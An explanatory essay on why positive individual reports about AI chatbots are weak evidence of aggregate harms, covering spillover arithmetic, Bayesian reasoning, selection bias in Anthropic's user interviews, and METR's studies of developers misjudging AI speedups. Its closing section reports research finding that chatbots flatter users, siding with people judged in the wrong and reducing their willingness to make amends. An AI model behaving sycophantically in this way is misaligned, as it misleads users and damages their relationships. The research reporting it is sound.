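# Why positive individual user experiences are weak evidence about aggregate AI harms

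## How one person's experience relates to a population's

Many people who use AI chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini say the chatbots help them finish work sooner, learn a subject they had given up on, or get patient answers late at night. Researchers and regulators want to know whether AI makes outcomes such as employment, loneliness or student learning worse across a whole population. Even if most users truthfully report that AI helps them, their reports are only weak evidence about the population, whether AI's overall effect turns out to be bad or good.

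Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*, published in March 2026, is a very large collection of such reports. In December 2025 Anthropic, which makes Claude, invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part. When asked whether AI had ever taken a step towards what they most wanted from it, 81% said yes. One participant, a healthcare worker in the United States, gets 100 to 150 text messages a day from doctors and nurses, and documentation used to take up much of the worker's attention. AI has relieved that pressure, and the worker now has more patience with nurses and more time to explain things to families.

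Even if the worker's account is all true, we can infer little from it about healthcare in general, because it is consistent with several different outcomes. The hospital might respond to the time saved by adding patients. The AI-drafted notes might contain errors that another doctor has to catch. Or the notes might be better than the old ones, in which case patients gain more than the worker does.

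A *first-person report* is what a user says about AI's effect on them, in a testimonial, a rating, an interview or a survey answer. Every such report depends on a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened otherwise, which nobody observes directly. The healthcare worker can remember life before AI but can't observe this year without it. The *individual effect* is the change in one person's outcome if only that person starts or stops using AI. The *total effect* is the change in everyone's outcomes if AI use in the whole population rises or falls. *Aggregate harm* is a worsening of a particular outcome, summed over a whole population of users and non-users, compared with a world with less AI or none. AI could worsen one outcome in aggregate and improve several others, so finding an aggregate harm doesn't show that AI is bad on balance.

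### The arithmetic

Economists and epidemiologists met this problem long before chatbots, in trials where treating one person changes what happens to the neighbours. Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, write the effect on a whole group, such as a village or a school, as a weighted sum. For AI the sum is:

population effect per head = s × (average effect on users) + (1 − s) × (average effect on non-users)

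Here s is the share of people who use AI, and both averages compare the present with a world in which nobody uses it. The individual effect is the gap between the two averages: how a user fares now, minus how the same person would fare as a non-user in a world still full of AI. Substitute that in, and the sum becomes:

population effect per head = s × (individual effect) + (average effect on non-users)

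The shortcut assumes that a user who quit would fare the same as today's non-users. Random assignment justifies that assumption in a trial, but it can't be guaranteed for AI because people choose for themselves whether to use it. The shortcut is still the quickest way to see how one person's experience relates to a population's. The numbers below are invented, on an arbitrary scale, for a population in which 60% of people use AI.

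| Individual effect | Effect on non-users | Effect on users | Population effect per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 | 0 | +5 | +3 |
| +5 | −4 | +1 | −1 |
| +5 | −6 | −1 | −3 |
| +1 | +6 | +7 | +6.6 |

In each of the top three rows, a user who says "I'm better off with it than I would be if I gave it up" is right, and the user's benefit is the same size. The population gains in one of those rows and loses in the other two. When the effect on non-users is −6, even the users are worse off than they would be if AI didn't exist, but each of them would still lose by quitting.

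Baird and colleagues give the example of a job-training course in a place where the number of jobs doesn't change. Graduates get jobs that other people would have got. Each graduate who credits the course is correct, but the course's effect on total employment is zero. Grant-writing workshops work the same way when total funding is fixed, and AI help with job applications plausibly does too, to the extent that it changes who gets the job and not how many jobs there are.

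Individual effects can also undersell a technology. A vaccine does little for one more person in a town where nearly everyone has already had it, because the others' immunity protects the holdouts, and still the town owes its health to the vaccine. Mosquito nets show how little the user may be able to tell. As Halloran, Auranen and colleagues (2017), in *Simulations for designing and interpreting intervention trials in infectious diseases*, point out, people without nets may get bitten more often when their neighbours sleep under them. If the nets carry insecticide, they kill mosquitoes that would otherwise have gone on to bite someone else. The person inside sleeps well either way. (Anyone who looks up this literature should watch the vocabulary: what Halloran and colleagues call the "overall effect" is the total effect here, and they use "total effect" for something narrower.)

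If one person's use of AI changes nothing for anybody else, then, as *Spillover Effects in Experimental Data* (2020) sets out, the indirect effect is zero and only the effect on users needs counting. Some uses must come close to this. A lawyer in India told Anthropic's interviewer about getting through 15 pages of *Hamlet* with AI turning the lines into simple English, and it's hard to see who else that affects.

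### Four gaps between the sum and the reports

Now compare the sum with what a collection of first-person reports contains.

Calculating the sum requires an average over all users, but the reports come from the users who speak up. Anthropic acknowledges that its interviewees were active users who had already found enough value to keep going, and that the interviewer asked about hopes before worries. People who tried Claude, had a bad time and left aren't in the sample. This is survivorship bias, a form of selection bias (the error that arises when the people observed differ from the people the conclusion is about).

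Totaling AI's effects across a population requires knowing its effect on each user, but users can report only the effects they notice. Teachers and academics in the Anthropic interviews were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as the average respondent to say they had seen AI weaken people's thinking at first hand, presumably in their students. Teachers may notice something that students miss in themselves, or they may be quicker to blame AI, and the interviews can't separate these explanations.

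Even users with perfect self-knowledge usually make the wrong comparison for judging AI's effect on a population. When asked what AI does for them, people naturally imagine giving it up alone while colleagues and competitors keep using it. That comparison captures the individual effect, and users make the same one when they say how much money they would want for giving AI up. A freelance software engineer in France told Anthropic's interviewer that the balance of work and rest hadn't changed at all, and that it took more and more running to stay in the same place. An engineer in that position might sincerely call AI indispensable and still prefer a world in which no one had it.

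Finally, the survey leaves out non-users. People without a Claude account got no invitation, nor did the healthcare worker's patients as patients, or the applicants who lost out to a better-polished cover letter. Harms and benefits that fall on someone other than the person who chose the action are called externalities. Most of them fall on non-users, so a survey of users has no data on them, whether it reaches eighty people or eighty thousand. These missing effects can determine whether the total effect is positive or negative. *Policy-relevant causal effect estimation using instrumental variables with interference* (2025) explains that a programme of any kind can have a positive direct effect and still be negative overall. Finding out requires estimating the spillover (the effect of one person's treatment on another's outcome) for people who received no treatment.

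Parts of this argument appeared in writing on AI some years ago, mostly as a point about law. In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) argued that European law relies on individuals to challenge harmful systems, but that they often won't. They may not notice the harm, think it too small to be worth challenging, or accept it in exchange for something they want. Smuha separates collective harm, which is a sum of harms to individuals, from societal harm, which damages an interest everyone shares, such as the rule of law. Aggregate harm is closer to collective harm, but also includes harm to people who never use the system.

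In *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, written for a wider audience, Thomas and Bartolo (2022) compare AI with air pollution, where someone with asthma who lives near a chemical plant may be unable to trace the illness to it. They also cite the writer L. M. Sacasas, who asks people to imagine everybody using a technology just as they do. This is very nearly the step from the individual effect to the total effect. Doug Belshaw's blog post *Individual benefits, societal harms?* (2025) likens generative AI to supermarket self-checkout, which Belshaw uses regularly but doubts is a net positive for society. In *Collective Societal Risks*, the Swedish government's trade agency, Kommerskollegium, argues that EU rules miss the cumulative effects of lawful AI systems.

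These writers explain why satisfied users and aggregate harm can coexist. Judging how much one satisfied user should change anyone's opinion is a separate question that requires some probability theory.

### What one satisfied user is worth

In the odds form of Bayes' rule, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003), the odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. The further the ratio is from 1 in either direction, the stronger the evidence. Evidence with a ratio close to 1 is weak because it would have been about as likely whether or not the hypothesis was true.

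Suppose 90% of users would be satisfied if AI did no aggregate harm to some outcome, and 85% would be if it did. Someone who thinks harm and no harm are equally likely picks one user at random and finds that the user is satisfied. The likelihood ratio for harm is 0.85 / 0.90, or about 0.94. The probability of harm therefore falls from 50% to 0.85 / (0.85 + 0.90), or about 48.6%, a drop of less than 1.5 percentage points.

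The 90% and 85% satisfaction rates are invented, and the conclusion depends on them. If aggregate harm would instead cut satisfaction from 90% to 45%, a single happy user would lower the estimated probability of harm from 50% to 33%, which is real evidence. The strength of the evidence therefore depends on how much users' satisfaction would drop if the harm were happening. It would drop a lot if the harm fell on users soon and visibly, but it might not drop at all if the harm fell on other people or users couldn't perceive it.

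### Why a million reports don't settle it

In principle, weak evidence adds up across many users. One user's experience shifts the belief by only 1.5 percentage points, but if exactly 900 of 1,000 randomly drawn users are satisfied, the figures above give odds of about 54,000 to 1 against aggregate harm.

This calculation treats the 90% and the 85% as known, but nobody knows them. A million randomly chosen reports would measure the satisfied share to within a tenth of a percentage point, but interpreting it would still require knowing what share to expect with aggregate harm and without it. To learn those figures for AI, someone would have to measure satisfaction in populations where they already knew whether AI was doing harm, and so didn't need the reports to find out.

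Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, analyse this situation. Two people watch an endless stream of signals about a hidden fact, and neither is certain how often each signal should appear in each possible state of the world. Both learn the long-run frequency of the signals, but they may never learn the fact, because either state could have produced that frequency. Their final beliefs depend on how plausible each of them found that frequency under each state. The main theorem shows that, for any standard model of this kind, some vanishingly small amount of uncertainty about the signals is enough to make both people nearly sure that they will disagree for ever. With AI the uncertainty isn't small, so people can fail to learn the fact even without this stronger result.

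Suppose a reader thinks aggregate harm is as likely as not. Without it, they expect the share of satisfied users to be anywhere from 80% to 95%, and with it anywhere from 75% to 95%, with every value in each range equally likely. A million reports then put the share at 88%. Each percentage point has a probability of 1/15 without harm and 1/20 with it, so the likelihood ratio is 0.75 and the reader's belief in harm falls from 50% to about 43%. Another billion reports would not lower it further, because they would only confirm that the share is 88%.

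Another reader might swap the two ranges, and the same million reports would then raise that reader's belief in harm to 57%. This would be reasonable if AI mainly helps its users take jobs, grades or customers from other people, because the better it does this, the happier its users are and the more other people lose. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for this uncertainty about which way a signal points, as well as how strongly. In one of their examples, inspectors search a country for nuclear residue. Residue at three sites looks like proof of a secret weapons programme, but residue in every building suggests that the instrument is broken. Similarly, a survey in which 99.9% of users were delighted would mostly be a reason to doubt the survey.

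### Stories of harm

One person's bad experience is also weak evidence about a population. A technical support specialist in the United States told Anthropic's interviewer that they lost their job in May because the company wanted an AI system to do the work. Even if this account is entirely accurate, it doesn't show that employment fell in technical support, let alone overall, or that the company would have kept the job without AI.

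A complaint from a randomly chosen user is stronger evidence than a satisfied user's report. With the earlier satisfaction rates of 90% in the harmless world and 85% in the harmful one, a dissatisfied user has a likelihood ratio of 0.15 / 0.10 in favour of harm. Meeting one raises the probability of harm from 50% to 60%, a much bigger change than the satisfied user produced. But few people come across stories of harm at random. They read the ones that a journalist, a lawyer or a recommendation algorithm picked out. Among a million users, 100,000 would be dissatisfied in the harmless world and 150,000 in the harmful one. Anybody looking for a terrible story would find one in either world, so the existence of such a story has a likelihood ratio of almost exactly 1.

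Medicine has dealt with this problem for decades. The FDA, the US medicines regulator, collects reports of bad reactions to drugs. It warns that nobody can be certain the drug caused the reaction, that publicity affects how many reports arrive, and that the reports can't show how often a side effect occurs.

Yet regulators often act on such reports. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* covers medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, and case reports formed part of the evidence for 71% of the withdrawals. Bayes' rule explains why that can be reasonable. If a healthy patient's liver fails days after the first dose of a new drug, the failure would have been very improbable without the drug, so the likelihood ratio is large. The case supports the claim that the drug can cause liver failure, but it takes another kind of study to estimate how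 often it does and whether the drug prevents more deaths than it causes.

One positive report is enough to establish that AI can help someone in a particular way. For example, a Ukrainian office worker who cannot speak built a text-to-speech program with Claude and now talks with friends at close to normal speed.

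## Who reports their experience and who does not

Other people read a user's opinion of AI only if the user tries AI, keeps using it, and answers when asked, and an editor or ranking algorithm then selects that answer over others. Any of these steps can favour people with good experiences, and when several do, the effects multiply.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2,000 people try a chatbot that leaves half of them better off and half worse off. Of the 1,000 it helped, 900 keep using it, compared with 300 of the 1,000 it harmed. The company then surveys the remaining users in the app. In the group it helped, 10% answer, compared with 5% in the group it harmed, so the company receives 90 good reports and 15 bad ones. It announces that 86% of users are better off, which is true of the people who answered, but the figure for everyone who tried the chatbot is 50%.

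Good experiences can also be underreported. Someone with a grievance may be keener to write a review than someone who is mildly pleased. Some people stop using a chatbot because it has helped them and they no longer need it. A student who passes a statistics exam with AI's help may then cancel the subscription and never see a survey.

The first filter is who takes up AI at all, and there is good evidence that it is strong. In late 2025 Anthropic (2026) surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who don't use AI, for its Anthropic Public Record series. About 6% used AI every day both for work and in their personal lives. These daily users were disproportionately young, male, urban, employed and college-educated, and nearly two-thirds described themselves as early to try new technology, compared with 30% of the public. Someone like that who says AI taught them to program might well have found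 another way to learn without it. The same tool might do more for a person less eager to try new technology, or it might do nothing.

### The bombers that came back

The usual illustration of survivorship bias is a story from the Second World War. American generals see that bombers return with most of their bullet holes in the fuselage, and want to put armour there. The statistician Abraham Wald tells them to armour the engines instead, because the planes hit in the engines didn't come back.

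The mathematician Bill Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, checked the records and found very little evidence for the best parts of the story. Wald did work on aircraft damage for the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, and wrote a set of memoranda on it around 1943. They are highly technical and don't recommend armouring any part of the aircraft. The detail about the military wanting to protect the parts with the most hits comes from a colleague, W. Allen Wallis, who recalled it in print decades later.

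Wald's memoranda, reprinted as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), include a hypothetical mission in which 400 planes set out and 359 return, with 202 hits between them. The engines make up 26.9% of each plane's area but have only 19.3% of the hits on returning planes, while the fuselage makes up 34.6% of the area and has 38.6% of the hits.

Wald assumes that enemy fire brought down all the missing planes, that shots land on each part in proportion to its area, and that a hit doesn't weaken a plane against the next one. From the numbers of planes that returned with no hits, one hit, two hits and so on, he calculates that a plane survives an average hit about 85% of the time. Bayes' rule then gives the figure for each part:

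chance of surviving a hit on a part = 0.85 × (its share of hits on returning planes) / (its share of all hits)

The probability that a plane survives a single engine hit is 0.85 × 0.193 / 0.269, or 0.61, so such a hit brings the plane down 39% of the time. A single fuselage hit brings it down 5% of the time.

Besides the damage on the returning planes, Wald knew how many planes had set out and the area of each part, from which he could work out where shots would land if every plane came back. People who read testimonials about AI usually don't know how many users tried a chatbot and gave up, or how often each kind of trouble would appear if everyone had stayed to describe it. If few current users mention some harm, it may be rare, or it may make the people it affects stop using the chatbot.

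Some users are missing from surveys because they quit after a bad experience. Others are too unwell to answer, since a person in a psychotic or depressive episode is unlikely to complete a 15-minute interview about their vision for AI. Some have died. If AI contributed to any of those illnesses or deaths, a survey of current users would miss the most serious harms.

In the blog post *anthropic research subject #80,508*, a participant in Anthropic's interviews describes talking to a chatbot a couple of years earlier, when they were ill and stressed by work. The chatbot encouraged them to keep dwelling on their insecurities, and they spent several days in a bad mental state. They recovered and kept using AI, so they later saw a pop-up in the Claude desktop app inviting them to take part in the interviews. Someone who had the same experience and stopped using chatbots would not have seen it.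 Even this participant mentioned the episode only at the end, when the interviewer asked whether there was anything else to add.

Harms that don't drive users away do show up in their reports. In the same interviews, 37% of people complained that AI's unreliability gets in the way of good decisions, and 79% of those had run into the problem themselves but were still using Claude.

### What ten million reports are worth

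It's tempting to think that a big enough pile of reports makes up for all this. Xiao-Li Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how far it does. The gap between a sample's average and the true population average is always the product of three quantities:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people differ on the outcome. The important term is ρ, the correlation across the whole population between whether a person responds and what that person would report. If happy users are more likely to respond, ρ is positive and the sample overstates how happy users are. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it holds for any sample as long as people answer accurately.

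Random sampling works because it keeps ρ extremely close to zero. Once people choose for themselves whether to respond, nothing keeps it there. Meng measures the damage by asking how large a random sample would have the same typical error, and the answer is very nearly:

effective sample size = f / ((1 − f)ρ²)

Suppose 1% of a population of a billion people report their experiences, and the correlation ρ between people's experiences and whether they report them is 0.005, which most researchers would call negligible. The effective sample size is 0.01 / (0.99 × 0.000025), or about 400, so the ten million reports are about as informative as 400 from people chosen at random. The formula uses the share of the population that reports rather than the number of reports, so with the same ρ, 80,000 reports from a population of eight million would also be about as informative as 400 random ones.

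A very small difference in behaviour is enough to do this. If half of the billion are satisfied, a ρ of 0.005 means that about 1.05% of satisfied people respond and 0.95% of dissatisfied people do. The sample then shows 52.5% satisfied instead of the true 50%. That 2.5-point error is as large as the typical error of a random sample of 400. Applying the standard formula for random samples to these responses would give a margin of error of about 0.03 points.

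An error of 2.5 points would be fine for many purposes, but ρ could be much larger without anyone knowing. If ρ were 0.05, with 1.5% of satisfied people and 0.5% of dissatisfied people responding, the ten million reports would show 75% satisfied and be only as accurate as a random sample of four. The invented chatbot survey at the start of this section, which gave a figure of 86%, is about as accurate as asking two people picked at random from everyone who tried the chatbot.

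The reports alone can't show ρ, the correlation between whether people respond and what they would say, because everyone in the sample responded. Meng could estimate it for a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election only because officials later counted the votes. His estimate was about −0.005 for Donald Trump's supporters, who were slightly less likely to report their preference. Nobody has an equivalent count of how AI has affected all its users.

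Covid vaccination offered another rare chance to check surveys against the truth, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention counted doses. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021), in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake*, compared that count with three surveys. One recruited people through Facebook and got about 250,000 responses a week. In April 2021 it was no more accurate than a random sample of 10 people would have been, and by May it overestimated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. Its error grew over the spring, so it also got the trend wrong. A survey that invites people through an AI app has much the same design, except that the app's owner is asking about its own kind of product.

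### The 81,000 interviews

All the selection filters applied to Anthropic's interviews. The invitation went out during a single week, so account holders who had stopped using Claude were unlikely to notice it. The interviewer also told people to expect 10 to 15 minutes of questions.

Overall, 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted, and Anthropic classed 67% as having a favourable view of AI in general. People also raised 2.3 concerns each on average. Unreliability was the most common, at 27%, and only 11% expressed no concern.

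A second analysis of the interviews, Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026), used Claude to rate how much more productive each person sounded, on a scale from 1 to 7. The mean was 5.1, which Anthropic describes as "substantially more productive". About 3% reported no gain or a loss, and 42% gave no clear indication either way. The scale is lopsided because 1 means less productive, 2 means no change, and 3 to 7 are gains of different sizes. Someone who finishes a four-hour job in half the time scores 5, three points above no change, but someone whose work now takes twice as long can score only one point below it.

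Publication is the last filter on which experiences readers see. Anthropic used Claude to pull out representative quotes, and staff then checked them for identifying details. The published article still gives some experiences much more space than their frequency would suggest. Emotional support made up only 6% of the answers about what AI had delivered, but the article quotes a Ukrainian soldier, a woman grieving for her mother and several others about it, explaining that these were among the most affecting responses. That's a sensible way to write an article, but a reader who judges by the number of quotes will overestimate how often people reported emotional support.

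The Public Record survey, which Anthropic ran at around the same time as the interviews, included people who don't use AI. In the survey, 64% of Americans said they were worried about AI taking jobs, while 22% of interviewees raised jobs and the economy as a concern. Most of that gap could come from the format, since survey respondents ticked harms from a list and interviewees answered an open question. Within the survey, where everyone was given the list, 54% of people who use AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 70% of people who don't use AI at all.

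Anthropic suggests that hands-on experience may make people less worried, by building skills or by revealing what AI can't do. Less worried people may also be more likely to take up AI. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, but either way, someone who asked only daily users would underestimate the public's concern by a wide margin.

The interviews are still useful for questions that don't depend on percentages. They turn up benefits and harms that a researcher wouldn't have thought to ask about. They can also reveal patterns among participants, such as that those who valued emotional support from AI were three times as likely as others to fear becoming dependent on it. Comparisons between groups are reliable only if selection works in roughly the same way in each. Respondents in poorer countries were more positive about AI than those in richer ones, but Anthropic points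 out that Claude's users are probably early adopters, and they may be a more unusual group in a country where few people use AI.

### When selection hides a benefit

So far the missing people have mostly been those whom AI failed, but a recent experiment on programmers was missing the people most enthusiastic about AI.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in a 2025 trial that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower. That August it began a follow-up with newer tools, in which 57 developers, 10 of them from the original trial, completed more than 800 tasks on their own projects (METR, 2026). The developers listed the tasks they planned to do, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each took.

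| Group | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates show a speedup, but both intervals include zero. METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said they avoided any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

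Leaving tasks out of an experiment could hide a real speedup. A developer might have ten tasks that would each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts three of them to one hour each and makes no difference to the other seven, so the total falls from 100 hours to 73. If the developer keeps those three out of the experiment, the measured speedup is zero. Random assignment doesn't fix this, because it makes the comparison fair only for the tasks that developers submit.

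METR's argument depends on the developers knowing which tasks AI would speed up, and METR warns that developers' estimates of their own speedups can be quite unreliable. But if the developers guessed no better than chance, holding tasks back would make little difference to the average. Holding tasks back would make the experiment overstate AI's benefit only if their guesses were worse than chance.

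The effects of other problems are harder to determine. METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put some people off regardless of their views on AI. Some developers didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. METR concludes that the data are only very weak evidence about how much the speedup has grown.

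### Partial remedies

The most reliable remedy is to choose people at random and work hard to get them to answer. The smallest of the three vaccine surveys, run by Axios and Ipsos, did this with only about 1,000 people at a time. Ipsos recruits its panel by post from a list of home addresses, and lends a tablet and an internet connection to people who have neither. Bradley and colleagues found that the survey's margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 waves. To study AI's effects, researchers could sample addresses the same way, or a company could draw a random sample from all accounts ever opened, including dormant ones.

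The cheaper alternative is weighting, or counting some answers more heavily so that the sample matches the population on characteristics such as age and education. It often helps, but it can't correct for differences that nobody has measured. The US Census Bureau weighted its own online survey for age, sex, education and race, and still overestimated vaccination by 14 points. The Public Record survey also applies quotas and weights to YouGov's online panel, so its stated margin of error of 0.6 points covers only chance variation in who was selected.

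Researchers can also try to reach the people who leave, or keep them from leaving. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks and so can't withhold any. It could also assign each developer to use AI for every task or for none, which would reduce withholding, but even more of the keenest AI users might refuse to join. Researchers can pay for follow-up calls to users who have quit, as long-running studies already have to do to limit dropout. To learn about users who have died, they would have to ask relatives, doctors and coroners.

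When some users don't answer a survey, researchers can still calculate how much the missing answers could change the result. If 1% of users answer and 80% of those are satisfied, the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8%, depending on the other 99%. If a researcher instead picks 1,000 users at random and 600 answer, of whom 480 are satisfied, the share among all 1,000 must be between 48% and 88%. If the researcher then reaches 200 of the 400 who didn't answer and 100 of them are satisfied, the range narrows to between 58% and 78%.

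An assumption can narrow the range further. In one memorandum, Wald assumed only that a damaged plane is never harder to bring down than an undamaged one, which was enough to put an upper limit on the chance that a given number of hits would down a plane. The researcher might similarly assume that the 200 people still missing are no more satisfied, on average, than the 200 who were hard to find, which would lower the top of the range to 68%. But some of the missing may be like the student who passed the exam and cancelled, so the wider range belongs in the report too.

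## What users misjudge about AI's effect on themselves

Even if every user answered a survey about AI's effect on them, their answers would still depend on guesses about what would have happened without AI. A programmer who finishes a job in 90 minutes with AI's help knows how long it took, but has to guess how long it would have taken otherwise. Researchers have checked such guesses in a few experiments, and people often guessed wrong, usually in AI's favour.

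### Sixteen programmers and their own time logs

The best-known check is METR's original trial, in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, which took about two hours each. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use it. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

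Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%, respectively.

The times came mainly from the developers' own records, and screen recordings gave nearly the same slowdown, so the developers hadn't lost track of how long their work took. They misjudged how long it would have taken without AI, which nobody could look up. On average, a job that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken 100 minutes without it, but a developer who believed AI had saved 20% must have supposed that it would have taken about 149.

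The same developers predicted fairly well which tasks would be long. Their forecasts correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times, both with AI and without it. But they misjudged the difference AI made, which they couldn't observe on any single task because nobody does the same task twice.

Even with careful records, any one developer would have struggled to tell whether AI was slowing them down. Tasks vary so much in length that even 246 of them left a wide interval around the estimated slowdown, and the average developer completed only about 15. If one developer's tasks varied as much as the whole set, a rough calculation puts that developer's interval at 36% less time with AI to 120% more. With an interval that wide, the developer couldn't detect a real slowdown of 19% or a real speedup of 20%.

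The screen recordings show that, with AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, checking AI's output, waiting for it and doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Distraction may also take up time. Ruby, a participant, recalls in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* opening social media while a prompt ran and staying there long after it had finished, though less so during the study itself.

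These developers knew their projects very well, which left AI little to add, and they used early-2025 tools. Becker and colleagues warned against assuming the same slowdown elsewhere, and METR now thinks AI probably speeds such developers up. The study still gives reason to doubt self-assessment, because skilled people got even the direction of the effect wrong after weeks of experience. But the estimate of their error, about 40 percentage points, is based on only 16 people. METR knows of no other study that has compared a survey and a field experiment on the same people and the same measure.

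### Three times as fast, but not three times as valuable

In May 2026 METR published a survey of 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. METR also asked respondents in three ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

Both answers can be honest, because people choose different tasks when they have AI. METR gives the example of an academic who uses AI to make a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. If this takes 10% of the working week and the rest of the work goes at the usual pace, doing the whole week's work by hand would have taken 0.9 + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 weeks. The academic can therefore truthfully report working 3.9 times as fast.

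But without AI, the academic would never have spent three weeks on a website, and would have spent that tenth of the week on something else. If the website is worth twice as much as the work it displaced, the value of the week's work rises by 10% (0.9 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1). If it is worth the same, the gain is zero. To report the value of AI correctly, a user has to consider what else they would have done without it, as well as how much longer the same work would have taken.

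People find it hard to estimate how much value AI adds to their work. METR expected two of its value questions to produce roughly equivalent answers, but they didn't. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. METR was able to examine public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. The 2025 trial may have made them appropriately cautious, or too cautious.

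The survey also has the selection problems described in the previous section. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and METR suspects that those who finish such surveys have unusual views about AI. METR still considers average gains of the reported size plausible.

### Easier work and faster work

AI can make a task much easier without making it much faster, and users may assume that an easier task is also a faster one. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, measured both ease and speed. They gave about 1,000 American adults short tasks, such as naming an Olympic medallist, finding a spelling mistake or reviewing a water bottle, and randomly assigned them either to work alone or to use a chatbot, which was then mandatory. A second sample of 600 people, about half of whom were also in the first, predicted how long the tasks would take.

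| | Without AI | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their unaided time fairly accurately, so nearly all of the error came from expecting AI to be twice as fast as it was. They may have thought about how quickly the answer appears and overlooked the time spent typing. Writing prompts took 49 seconds on average, and dealing with the replies took another 38. On the easiest versions of the tasks, people with AI were 10 seconds slower than people without it.

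On a 7-point scale, people who worked alone rated their mental effort at 2.36, and people with AI rated theirs at 1.74, about a quarter lower. People with AI took only 8% less time, a difference too small to rule out chance. Users would therefore have been right to say that AI made these tasks easier, but wrong to conclude that it made the work much faster. Yu and colleagues point out that pleasantness and mental load affect people's sense of time, though they didn't test whether this explains their result.

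People also underestimated how often they would use AI. In another of the experiments, people who could use AI did so on 47% of tasks, while a separate group asked about the same tasks said they would choose it for only 33%. For five of the tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, about 2% of people said they would want AI, but between 21% and 54% of those who did the tasks used it.

Using AI did not correct these errors in an experiment by Yu and colleagues. Some people did two tasks with AI and others did two by hand. Everyone then chose whether to use AI for two more easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it 44.5% of the time, compared with 27.7% for those who had started by hand. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, although on the whole both groups did agree. The people who started with AI had not done those tasks by hand, so they could not compare the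 two.

The experiments have limits. Yu and colleagues compared average predictions with average measurements, so they found an error in the average, not in any particular person's prediction. Every task took less than five minutes, the participants had little at stake, and the chatbot ran on GPT-4o, an old model. The 49 seconds of typing would hardly matter on a job that takes AI minutes but would take a person more than a week.

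### Why flattering advice gets good ratings

A stopwatch can measure speed, but no comparable tool exists for judging the personal advice people get from AI, so the usual substitute is to ask them whether they were satisfied.

Users' satisfaction with an AI can change even when their performance doesn't. In *How Users Perceive Mixed-Initiative AI* (Luo, Caetano and colleagues, 2026), 66 people solved sliding-block puzzles with help from an AI. Two versions used the same algorithm, but one gave help when the user pressed a button and the other gave it automatically after a pause whose length the user had set. People performed about equally well with both versions but thought better of the AI when its help came automatically.

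Flattering advice can make users more satisfied while leading to worse results. Researchers call a chatbot sycophantic if it agrees with users or praises them too readily. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The tests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases on average.

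They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own past over eight rounds of live chat with a chatbot instructed to either back or criticise them.

After the live chat, people who had talked to the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship than people who had talked to the critical one. The flattered group also rated the replies 9% higher for quality and were 13% more likely to say they would come back with similar questions. The differences in how right people felt and how willing they were to repair the relationship were larger in the imagined disputes.

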